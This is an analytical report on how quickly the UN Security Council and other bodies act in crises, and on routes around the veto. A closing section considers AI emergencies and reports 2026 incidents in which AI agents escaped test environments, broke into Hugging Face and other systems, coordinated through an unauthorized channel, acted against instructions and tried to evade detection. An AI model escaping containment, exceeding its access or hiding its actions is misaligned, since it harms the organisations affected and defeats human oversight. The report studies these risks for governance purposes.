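A conflict can sit on the agenda for years without a resolution, and a typical decision time is hard to give. *Action or inaction* (Allen and Yuen, 2020) compiles daily records of the meetings, consultations, resolutions, presidential statements and vetoes on every agenda item from 1994 to 2013. Binder and Golub report that Allen and Yuen, in earlier work on how long the Council takes to act on such items, suspected that permanent members kept matters tied to their own interests off the agenda. If they were right, any average decision time makes the Council look faster than it is, because it leaves out some of the hardest cases.

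The Council meets often. From 2017 to 2019, it averaged 281 public meetings, 131 closed consultations and 56 resolutions a year, according to Allen and Yuen (2022) in *Bargaining in the UN Security Council*. Many of the meetings concerned existing peacekeeping missions. Allen and Yuen also find that the Council is much less likely to meet on an issue when the permanent members' preferences are far apart.

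A 2023 study by Lundgren and Klamberg, cited in Finke's *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, found instead that regional conflicts that divided the members were more likely to reach a public meeting. They point to the Western drafts on Syria, whose sponsors knew that Russia and China would veto them. The two findings may concern different kinds of division. Binder and Golub, who also found that disagreement slows the Council, measured disagreement by votes in the General Assembly on all kinds of subjects. Governments that usually disagree may be slow to take up a distant war, but a government with a grievance about a particular war may want to air it in public.

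Finke's work suggests why the Council condemns faster than it authorizes. A resolution that states a position on an acute threat needs little preparation. A peacekeeping mandate needs money, planning and the goodwill of states outside the Council, and the talks last longer than any one country's month as president. Finke compared speeches and votes from 1995 to 2020. Members whose speeches resembled the president's were more likely to vote for resolutions on acute threats, but the resemblance made no difference to votes on resolutions that needed long-term planning. Finke tested influence and did not measure how long decisions took, but the cases fit the distinction. For example, the Council condemned the invasion of Kuwait at once but took 119 days to authorize war.

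### From the resolution to the troops

In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) studied 28 UN missions of at least 1,000 troops that began between 1991 and 2015. They divided each country's contribution into groups of 100 soldiers and counted the months from the resolution to each group's arrival. The median group took one month to arrive in Somalia, the fastest case, and more than a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the slowest.

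These figures understate how long deployments take, because the researchers dropped the few groups that took more than three years and, since promises of troops are confidential, could count only soldiers who eventually came. They also excluded reinforcements for existing missions, such as the larger force for Rwanda in May 1994, and "re-hatted" troops, who are already in the country with another force and come under UN command.

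Much of the variation came from the governments that supplied the soldiers. On any given date, troops from a country that had received refugees from the conflict were 65 per cent more likely to deploy than comparable troops from elsewhere. Countries that spent little per soldier also deployed faster, perhaps because the UN's flat payment, $1,428 per soldier per month when the study appeared, was worth more to them. Where parliament had to approve a deployment, the median wait was six months, compared with four where it did not. Sweden, which usually needs such approval, took over a year on average, while Norway, which does not, took four months.

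Military strength sped up deployment only in a mission's first months, and distance made no measurable difference. Troops took longer to reach large countries, where bases may be remote. Lundgren and colleagues also found that missions in the 2000s and 2010s deployed more slowly than those of the 1990s, despite two decades of reforms meant to make deployment faster.

Regional organizations are not obviously faster. In *Time to React*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt timed 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009 by the African Union, the European Union, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe and the Organization of American States. Her count ran from the request by the host government or the UN to the start of the operation on the ground. The African Union was the fastest, averaging 3.8 months, and the richer European Union was the slowest, averaging six months, according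 to the Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014). After interviewing 50 ambassadors, Hardt attributed the difference to informal talks and personal friendships among the African delegates.

The reviewer, Michael Snyder, was not fully convinced, because Hardt had not accounted for what each organization sent. Governments presumably think harder about sending a combat-ready force than a few civilian monitors. Snyder also questioned whether a quick start is worth much if the soldiers arrive without proper equipment.

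### The 30-day and 90-day targets

In August 2000 a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, set a standard for how quickly the UN should be able to deploy peacekeepers. All the authorized troops should be in place within 30 days of the resolution for a traditional mission, such as one that monitors a ceasefire between two states, and within 90 days for a complex mission, such as one in a country coming out of civil war.

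The target was ambitious, but there was a precedent, as the UN had sent 14,000 peacekeepers to the Congo in five weeks in 1960. Member states weakened the target within months. *Slow Progress on UN Rapid Deployment* (Coleman, Lundgren and Oksamytna, 2021) found that by December 2000 the responsible committee had endorsed the two time limits but dropped the word "fully". From then on, officials and diplomats increasingly took rapid deployment to mean getting a first brigade of a few thousand soldiers into the country. That figure came partly from Dallaire's claim about what 5,000 troops could have done in Rwanda.

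Coleman and colleagues recorded how long each mission took to reach 25 and 75 per cent of its authorized troops. They found that only two of the 13 missions begun since 2000 reached 75 per cent within 90 days: Chad and the Central African Republic (2009) and South Sudan (2011). Both took over soldiers who were already there. Burundi's mission missed the 90-day mark by two days, but that gap means little because the UN publishes troop numbers only once a month. The median time to reach 75 per cent was 122 days, and Darfur's mission took 639. Brahimi's test was stricter because it required the whole force.

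Ten of the 13 missions had a quarter of their troops in place within 90 days. Across all the missions in the data, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between how long a mission took to reach the first quarter and how much longer it took to reach three-quarters. Missions of the 2010s, helped by re-hatting, reached the first quarter sooner than earlier ones but took longer to deploy the rest.

Slow deployment can be dangerous. In Sierra Leone, rebels took 500 peacekeepers hostage in May 2000 while the UN force was still arriving. The UN force in Mali began in 2013 with 6,161 African troops transferred to UN command, 55 per cent of its authorized strength. Seven months later it still had only about half its authorized troops, and France's defence minister blamed a wave of attacks in the north on the force's absence there. Coleman and colleagues accept that a partial force may be better than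 none, since it can at least protect mediators or reassure people in the capital.

The UN's current scheme dates from 2015. At its top level, governments promise to deploy units within 60 days of a request, and the UN aims to have about 4,000 troops and police at that level. Missions authorized between 1992 and 2016 started with an average ceiling of nearly 10,000 troops. Oliver Ulich, one of the officials who designed the scheme, said that anyone who proposed deploying a whole mission in three months would "get laughed out of the room". The UN says eleven units have deployed from the 60-day level since the scheme began.

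### The cases side by side

The table gives agenda, decision and deployment time, in days, for the crises in this reference. Agenda and decision time are counted from the date in the first column. Deployment time ends with the first arrival unless the entry gives a different measure. "At most" means the figure is an upper limit, based on the date of the first resolution.

| Crisis and starting date | Agenda time | What the Council decided | Decision time | Deployment time |
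|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: invasion, 25 June 1950 | 0 | Military help for South Korea | 2 | 0; American aircraft already in action |
| Kuwait: invasion, 2 August 1990 | 0 | Trade embargo on Iraq | 4 | Binding at once |
| | | Force against Iraq | 119 | 49 |
| Rwanda: killing begins, 6 April 1994 | 1 | UN force of 5,500 | 41 | Only 550 troops in place after 69 days |
| | | French-led operation | 77 | 0 |
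| East Timor: ballot result, 4 September 1999 | At most 11 | Australian-led force | 11 | 5 |
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | 1 | Counter-terrorism duties for all states | 17 | Binding at once; reports due within 90 days |
| Libya: first protests, 15 February 2011 | At most 11 | Force to protect civilians | 30 | 2 |
| Syria: first protests, 15 March 2011 | 43 | Unarmed observers | 396 | 2 |
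| | | Aid without government consent | 1,217 | 10 |
| Syria: Ghouta gas attack, 21 August 2013 | Closed talks on day 0 | Removal of chemical weapons | 37 | 4 |
| Ebola: WHO emergency, 8 August 2014 | 41 | Appeal for medical aid | 41 | UN mission created next day, without a Council mandate |
| COVID-19: WHO emergency, 30 January 2020 | Closed talks on day 70 | Demand for ceasefires | 153 | Nothing to deploy |
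| Ukraine: invasion, 24 February 2022 | 0 | No authorization; veto on day 1 | None | None |
| Hormuz: war begins, 28 February 2026 | At most 11 | No authorization; veto on day 38 | None | None |

Comparing decisions by speed alone ignores differences in their content. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes timing how long organizations take to recognize a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, and also recording how precise and binding each measure is. By that standard, imposing binding counter-terrorism duties in 17 days in 2001 was more impressive than issuing the Ebola appeal in 41 days, by more than the difference in days suggests. A mission that arrives quickly may also achieve little at first. The International Peace Institute's *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017) records complaints that the mission of September 2014 was too top-down in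 its early stage and failed to involve affected communities.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Early meetings did little to speed up decisions. The Council met on Rwanda after one day but took another 40 days to authorize a larger peacekeeping force. It was in session when Russia invaded Ukraine, and it has authorized no action in the war since. In both cases it was already dealing with the country, which may be why it met so quickly.

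The permanent members' positions explain much more. When the Council took 30 days or less to decide, no permanent member present was determined to block the decision. This matches Binder and Golub's finding that permanent members' ties to a country slow the Council down. But delay can also have causes other than a permanent member protecting a country, as Rwanda and COVID-19 show.

The first troops or staff arrived within five days when a government or coalition already had forces within reach, or when an existing agency had trained staff. The war over Kuwait began later only because the resolution gave Iraq 47 days to leave. Deployment took months when the UN had to collect soldiers from its members. The original UN force for Rwanda, which the Council authorized in October 1993 during a peace process, took about four months to reach three-quarters of its strength. The reinforcements of 1994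 were therefore late even by the UN's ordinary standards. East Timor had both a fast and a slow deployment, but the UN force was less urgent there once the Australians had restored order.

### What so small a sample cannot show

An average of the times in the table would be meaningless. Some crises are in the table because the Council acted unusually fast, and others because it failed conspicuously. The table leaves out the large majority of civil conflicts, which never reached the Council's agenda. It therefore can't be used to estimate the odds that the Council will act within, say, 30 days of the next crisis. Adding other cases, such as Gaza, could easily change the overall pattern. According to CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*, the Council passed a ceasefire resolution on Gaza 171 days into the war, after the United States had vetoed four proposals, and Israel immediately announced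 that it would ignore the resolution.

Most of the quick authorizations of force had all three likely causes of speed: a willing power, forces within reach and no permanent member determined to veto. There are too few cases to tell how much each contributed, or whether two would have been enough.

Even the ranking of cases by speed depends on the starting dates. The Council authorized a force for East Timor 162 days after the massacre at Liquiçá in April 1999. It enlarged the force in Rwanda 126 days after Dallaire's cable of 11 January 1994. Measured from those dates, the East Timor decision, otherwise one of the Council's quickest authorizations, took longer than the Rwanda decision, its most notorious delay.

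## Ways to act when the Council is blocked

When the Council has been blocked, governments have taken the matter to the General Assembly, pressed the permanent members not to use their vetoes, relied on a decision the Council had made in advance, or acted without its permission.

### The General Assembly

The Council stopped passing quick resolutions on Korea when the Soviet delegate returned in August 1950, so the United States and its allies turned to the General Assembly. On 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as "Uniting for Peace". If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the resolution has the Assembly take up the matter at once and allows it to recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

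If the General Assembly is not sitting, it can open an emergency special session within 24 hours. Any nine Security Council members can call one, with no veto, as can a majority of UN members. Recommendations need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The United Nations' *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?* counts 13 uses of the procedure between 1951 and 2022, eight by the Council and five by the Assembly. Eleven of these were emergency sessions. Members can adjourn a session and reopen it without needing another Council veto to trigger it, as they have done repeatedly with the session on the Palestinian territories that began in 1997.

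In the autumn of 1956 the Assembly used the procedure twice within a week, with very different results. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. The next day, Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November and began setting up the first armed UN peacekeeping force three days later. Its first soldiers reached Egypt on 15 November, 17 days after the invasion. On 4 November, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its own invasion of Hungary. That day the Assembly called on it to withdraw, but Soviet troops crushed the uprising. The Assembly later set up a committee to collect evidence, according to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*.

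The General Assembly acted equally fast on Suez and Hungary in 1956. But in the Suez crisis, the United States opposed the attack on Egypt and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, and Egypt agreed to host the peacekeepers. Nobody had comparable influence over the Soviet Union. The Assembly's vote on Ukraine in March 2022, six days after the invasion, had no more effect on Russia's army than its votes on Hungary had on the Soviet army.

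Even in an emergency session, the Assembly can only recommend action to states. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) cites a 1962 International Court of Justice opinion that matters requiring coercion should go back to the Council. The Assembly may still create its own bodies, including peacekeeping missions, but these need the consent of the state where they deploy.

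The General Assembly has recommended force under the Uniting for Peace procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea. Security Council Report notes that scholars disagree about whether this added anything to the Council's earlier resolutions. Some also argue that the Assembly can recommend helping a state defend itself, but cannot permit force that the Charter forbids. On that view, it could not authorize an intervention against a government that has attacked nobody and refuses help, which is the case where states most need the Council.

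The General Assembly may no longer need the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution to take the steps within its power after a veto, as Johnson (2014) argued in *Uniting for Peace*. The Assembly now meets throughout the year and routinely discusses matters also before the Council, so an emergency session mainly adds urgency and publicity. Some results of Assembly action have come slowly. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended a register of the damage Russia had done in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, created one six months later.

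### A debate after every veto

Since 26 April 2022, the General Assembly has had to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. Resolution 76/262, an initiative led by Liechtenstein and adopted without a vote, created this rule. The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but every member that had cast a veto under the rule had chosen to speak by the time Security Council Report reviewed the practice in March 2026.

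The Assembly has kept to the timetable in recent cases. It debated the Hormuz veto after nine days, the Iran veto of September 2026 after fourteen and the Western Sahara veto after eleven. But the rule requires only a debate, and Gaston found that neither of the two vetoes in the Assembly's 2025–26 session, on Gaza and on Hormuz, led to an Assembly resolution. In both debates, delegations called for steps that the Assembly has often endorsed, such as a ceasefire or mediation by the Secretary-General, but did not put them to a vote. The Assembly also failed to step in on several other crises that year, including the war in Sudan and the American seizure of Venezuela's president.

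Vetoes have not become rarer under the rule. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. The rule might still have discouraged some vetoes, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Security Council Report describes a proposal for a standing working group that would help prepare an Assembly resolution after each veto. The group could save time, but it could also add a committee to work that willing governments already do themselves.

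The end of the Western Sahara mission in October 2026 gave the General Assembly a chance to do more than debate. The vetoed American draft would have continued the mission under another name, but it also called Morocco's autonomy plan the "only basis" for negotiations. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) reports that Russia objected that this prejudged the outcome. The ceasefire had already broken down in 2020. In the Assembly's debate on 10 and 11 November, governments worried that the peacekeepers' departure would leave nobody to monitor the front line or calm incidents.

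A week later Gaston urged the Assembly to preserve the mission's main functions on its own authority. The Assembly has a long history of establishing missions, extending their mandates or functions, and supporting them in other ways, according to United Nations University. In 1958, for example, the Assembly gave UN observers in Lebanon more tasks after the Council deadlocked.

A new mission in Western Sahara would be harder to arrange. It would need the consent of Morocco, which controls most of the territory, as Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) notes. Morocco has little reason to accept a mandate less favourable than the one Russia vetoed. Twelve of the fifteen Council members had also declined to support Russia's plain one-year extension, which suggests that a two-thirds majority in the Assembly would be hard to win. The old mission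 is already closing down, so each week of discussion makes it more likely that a successor would have to start from nothing.

### Promises of restraint

Changing the veto would require amending the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council, would have to ratify the amendment, so any one of the five could block it. Reformers have therefore asked the permanent members to promise restraint in using the veto.

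In 2001 a commission launched by Canada proposed that permanent members not veto military action to protect civilians if a majority supported it, unless their own vital interests were at stake. World leaders left any such promise out of their 2005 summit declaration, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected. Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015, during the war in Syria.

| Measure | What it involves | Support | Permanent members in favour |
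|---|---|---|---|
| French-Mexican declaration, 2015 | Permanent members would agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity | 107 states | France |
| Code of conduct, 2015 | Any Council member would refrain from voting against a credible draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes | 130 states | France, United Kingdom |
| Debate rule, 2022 | The Assembly debates each veto | Adopted without a vote; 83 co-sponsors | France, United Kingdom, United States |

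Security Council Report gives these totals for the two pledges as of April 2026. Neither pledge has clearly changed a permanent member's vote. France and the United Kingdom last used their vetoes 26 years before they signed, and China, Russia and the United States, which have cast all the vetoes since, have not joined. The pledges might have made France or Britain less willing to threaten a veto in private, but nobody keeps a record of such threats.

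Even if every state supported the code of conduct, it would leave gaps. It applies only to votes against a draft, so a member can abstain without breaking it, and seven abstentions defeat a draft just as a veto does. The signatories must also judge for themselves whether atrocities are under way and whether a draft is "credible", a condition Britain wanted. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could identify such cases, perhaps at the request of fifty states. That would take time, and a permanent member protecting an ally would probably dispute the finding.

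Some lawyers argue that international law already forbids a veto that blocks action against atrocities. In September 2025 Slovenia's president proposed asking the International Court of Justice for its opinion on this. Other lawyers doubt that the law forbids such vetoes, because governments worded the 2005 summit declaration to avoid creating a legal obligation to act.

### The duty to abstain

Council members have for decades ignored the Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain, even though the rule, unlike a pledge, is already law. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no other member mentioned the rule. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members were wary of a precedent that might later prevent them from voting.

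Interest in the rule revived after the invasion of Ukraine. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming the UN, governments called for full adherence to it. On 27 March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution that would have defined a "party to a dispute" and called on Council members to apply the definition. Gaston reports that the sponsors did not formally submit the draft during the Assembly session that ended in September. In June Liechtenstein (2026) acknowledged Egypt's comment that enforcing the rule was no substitute for reforming the Council, and in July it told the Council that it still hoped states would act on the rule together.

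A definition would settle only some of the arguments. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft on the war in Sudan that the other fourteen members supported. *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) argues that Russia was a party because it was involved in the war, and that the draft concerned peaceful settlement because it urged a halt to the fighting and recommended mediation without ordering anything. Both points are disputable. A government that supplies or supports one side in a civil war is less obviously a party than an invader is.

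In an urgent crisis, the rule's exemption for sanctions and force matters more. Sponsors could present a draft as peaceful settlement to stop a party from vetoing it, but they would then give up the measures most likely to stop that party. The rule also would not have helped Bahrain over Hormuz, because China and Russia were not fighting in the Gulf and could still have voted.

### Snapback: deciding in advance

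In 2015 the Council created a way to reimpose sanctions on Iran that no permanent member could veto. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme under a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and lifted the sanctions the Council had imposed since 2006, but any participating state could trigger their return, or "snapback", by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance".

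The notification gave the Council 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the draft passed, the old sanctions came back automatically. Imposing sanctions normally requires nine votes and no veto, but here keeping them lifted did. Russia and China therefore could not use a veto to protect Iran, while Britain, France or the United States could veto continued relief.

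The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen other Council members rejected its right to do so, and the attempt failed. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, tried the procedure themselves.

| Date (2025) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 0 | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council of Iran's non-performance |
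| 19 September | 22 | A draft to keep the sanctions lifted gets four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions |
| 26 September | 29 | A Russian and Chinese draft to delay the deadline by six months fails by the same count |
| 27 September | 30 | The sanctions return at 8 p.m. in New York |
| 18 October | 51 | Resolution 2231 reaches its original expiry date; China, Iran and Russia declare it over |

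The procedure restored the sanctions on time, including an arms embargo, restrictions on nuclear and missile work, and asset freezes. But Russia and China refused to recognize the result. They argued that the three European governments' notification was invalid because those governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. In their view, resolution 2231 had then expired on schedule and no sanctions remained.

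Snapback removed the veto from only one decision, and the sanctions still needed other decisions to work. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the argument over Iran was still keeping the Council from agreeing on that year's committee chairs and vice-chairs. Members normally fill these posts by consensus, so a majority could not simply outvote the objectors.

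On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions on Iran, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026). They could veto it because extending the panel was an ordinary Council decision. In the Assembly's debate on 1 October, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of American strikes during negotiations. A European Union diplomat replied that no state should prevent the Council from functioning properly, Global Issues reported.

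The advance decision was still the only one of these routes to produce binding measures against the wishes of two permanent members. A more durable version would have to keep the monitors' mandate in force as long as the sanctions last, settle who leads the committee, and state more clearly who may trigger it. The permanent members would also have to agree to it beforehand. They did so in 2015 because all five wanted the nuclear deal, but Russia and China might be reluctant to accept such a clause again after it was used against their wishes.

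### Kosovo: acting without permission

In 1998 Yugoslav and Serbian forces under President Slobodan Milošević were fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and driving civilians from their homes. The Council imposed an arms embargo in March and demanded a ceasefire in September, but it did not authorize force. NATO governments expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution authorizing force, so they never put one to a vote. On 15 January 1999 Serbian forces killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. Peace talks in France then failed, and NATO began bombing on 24 March, 68 days after the massacre.

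Two days later Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing, but its draft got only three votes, with twelve against. The bombing lasted 78 days, far longer than many NATO officials had expected. During that time Serbian forces expelled more than 800,000 Albanians, and NATO bombs killed about 500 civilians. Milošević then agreed to withdraw his troops. On 10 June the Council adopted resolution 1244, which authorized an international force in Kosovo, and the first NATO-led troops entered two days later. The resolution gave these troops a legal mandate but did not declare the earlier bombing lawful.

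An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". It found that the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression but had not prevented the mass expulsions. Anyone who accepts that verdict still has to explain who may decide that an illegal war is legitimate. When Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he cited NATO's bombing of Belgrade without the Council's approval. Russia would probably have invaded without that precedent, but could use it to defend the invasion.

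Acting first can also be slow. NATO had aircraft at bases in Italy but spent more than two months negotiating after Račak, partly because its members also had to agree among themselves. Only states with enough military power to act and a target they are willing to fight can use this route.

### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the Council from ordering a war between great powers. If eleven votes had been enough in February 2022, the Council could have authorized force against Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. Such a confrontation might arise quickly even when neither side wants one. In Kosovo in June 1999, Russian troops reached Pristina airport before NATO's, and the British general commanding the NATO force refused an American superior's order to block the runway, saying he would not start a third world war.

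Russia also argues that the veto encourages compromise, because a resolution's sponsors have to negotiate if they need Russia's consent. Such compromises sometimes happen, as in 2013 over Syria's chemical weapons.

Another argument for the veto is that it slows action based on bad evidence. In early 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain wanted a resolution that would clear the way for invading Iraq, which they accused of hiding chemical and biological weapons. France said it would vote no. On 17 March the sponsors gave up on a vote, and three days later the invasion began. Investigators later found no stockpiles of such weapons. If the Council had approved the war, it would have endorsed a false claim and perhaps persuaded more governments to take part.

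Critics can reply that the threatened veto did not stop the invasion of Iraq. It may not have decided the Council's position either, because the sponsors were probably several votes short of the nine needed to pass a resolution. Requiring broad support can therefore guard against bad evidence without giving any single state a veto. In Syria, the veto made better evidence harder to get, because Russia used it in 2017 to end the chemical weapons investigation.

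The argument that the veto prevents great-power war is harder to answer, because nobody can know which wars it prevented. But the risk of such a war is a reason to be cautious about using force against a permanent member or its troops, and the veto covers much more than that. It has blocked drafts on aid convoys, investigations and the panel of experts on Iran, none of which would have authorized force against a nuclear power.

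Permanent members can object, citing the warning from the San Francisco conference that early steps may end in enforcement, and Russia can point to Libya. Limiting the veto to force, and perhaps sanctions, would partly address that concern, because any later escalation would still need the permanent members' consent. But they could no longer block embarrassing findings or aid to their allies' opponents, and they would have to give up that power voluntarily.

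## An AI emergency that unfolds within weeks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. By comparison, the Security Council took 11 days to authorize a force for East Timor, one of its fastest decisions of that kind.

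The attack was a small-scale preview of an AI emergency, in which an AI system or people using one threaten harm across borders and must be stopped within days or weeks.

### Which emergencies would need the Council

The United States could have dealt with the Hugging Face attack under its own law, without the Council, because both companies are American. Any government can shut down a data centre on its own territory if national law allows it, and can invite foreign specialists to help.

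Outside authority matters when the host government refuses to act. The government may not believe the evidence, or may value the system enough to accept the danger. It may have built the system itself, perhaps for its army. In a country split by civil war, there may be no government able to give valid consent to outside action.

The Council could also be useful when no government objects. If an AI system had copied itself onto servers in forty countries, some governments would react within hours and others within months. Only the Council can order all of them to act, as it did in 2001 when it ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets.

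A state under attack might not wait for the Council. If an AI system wrecked its power grid or killed hospital patients, the state could claim self-defence under Article 51. Lawyers disagree about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack, and about whether a state may strike inside another country whose government neither ordered nor controlled the attack. Lesser harm would not justify force. For example, few lawyers would call the intrusion that Australia's prime minister revealed in September 2026 an armed attack. One of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

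### How fast the danger could develop

The incidents of 2026 are the best direct evidence of how AI systems behave when they escape human control. A UN scientific panel found that the agents in the July attack had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' real systems during similar tests.

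Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who co-chairs that panel, told the Council in September that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. If a system hides what it is doing, governments may not learn of the danger until long after it began. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of exaggerating the risks for marketing, but said independent experts had validated the evidence.

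These incidents involved known developers and no reported deaths. They show that agents can do a lot in a few days, but not how quickly agents could cause a catastrophe, which depends partly on how fast the systems improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council that developers could lose control if capabilities accelerated faster than they could manage. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that systems could "soon" improve themselves.

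*AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over most AI research in 2027 and becoming far more capable than any human within about a year. In the scenario, a company's safety team finds signs that its newest system is working against its instructions, and a committee must decide within weeks whether to stop using it. The scenario assumes that automated researchers can keep making discoveries without long waits for computing power or experimental results. If either caused long delays, governments would have more time.

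In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly and keep it under control as they do so. Their argument is stronger for the economy than for computer break-ins, since an AI agent can enter a badly protected server without waiting for anyone to adopt it. But their argument is still a good reason to doubt that a break-in would quickly lead to mass deaths, which would usually require physical equipment, human help or the failure of several defences at once.

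Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was also wary of alarm, although AI agents had attacked his company. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he warned the Council against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. He was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

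Three weeks is a useful period to test because some of the Council's past decisions would fit into it and others would not, but nothing here shows that a government would have three weeks to act. A five-day attack would be over before any resolution could help. A danger that built up over a year would leave enough time for a vote, but a permanent member might still veto the resolution.

### What the Council has done about AI

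Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States convened the second in December 2024, and South Korea convened the third on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most members saw AI as both useful and a potential threat to peace, but disagreed about the Council's role. Some thought it should anticipate new dangers, while others preferred to leave AI to the General Assembly and specialized forums. Russia worried that the Council would pre-empt their work.

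Members have also discussed AI informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a meeting in December 2023 that covered hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece issued a statement on AI and security. The statement represented only those four members, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

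The Council first met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, on 23 September 2026. That was 54 to 84 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, depending on which day in July the count starts. France chaired the meeting and invited Bengio, Amodei, Delangue and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to speak. On 24 November the Council met again to discuss how AI and drones are changing war, and António Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported.

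The Council has not used any of these meetings to impose duties on AI developers or the states that host them. It has not created an AI committee or agreed in advance what it would do in an emergency. Even passing references to technology can be contentious. Global Issues reported tense talks over such references in a presidential statement on terrorism that members were due to adopt on 11 September 2026.

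The permanent members' positions make a binding decision unlikely for now. At the 2025 meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected international control of AI (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). A year later he told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump again opposed global rules in Shenzhen in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

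Russia's deputy ambassador also said in September that states should decide on AI controls nationally, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua by 尚 and 谭 (2026). At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation and for equal attention to development and security. President Xi Jinping has urged Washington to coordinate on AI safety. But China has often opposed coercion inside other countries, and its support for cooperation does not commit it to accepting outside orders about its own data centres.

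France made the fullest case for involving the Council. It argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Its foreign minister urged states to write common rules through the UN. Britain's foreign secretary called for better protection against AI accidents and more openness from companies.

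The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September 2026, finds that the Council lacks regular access to technical experts and that its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI. It also finds that members have hardly worked out when such harm would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. The Ebola resolution suggests that members could settle the Article 39 question quickly if they wanted to, because they declared that epidemic a threat to peace at their first meeting on it.

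### Twenty-one days: a worked example

Suppose that on day 0 a security firm finds an AI system breaking into hospitals and electricity companies in several countries. The system runs mainly in one data centre, but it is trying to copy itself elsewhere. Experts believe that after day 21 there will be too many copies to find. The host government refuses to shut the system down.

Before governments can ask the Council to act, they need to show which system is responsible, where it is running and who, if anyone, is directing it. In July, Hugging Face could examine its own servers, and OpenAI knew which agents it had been testing. A hostile host would not let outsiders examine its servers or tell them which agents it was running.

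Seven days is an optimistic allowance for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, it can take up to 108 hours more before they enter the site, and the inspection can last 84 hours. That adds up to eight and a half days, even with trained inspectors and an existing treaty. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

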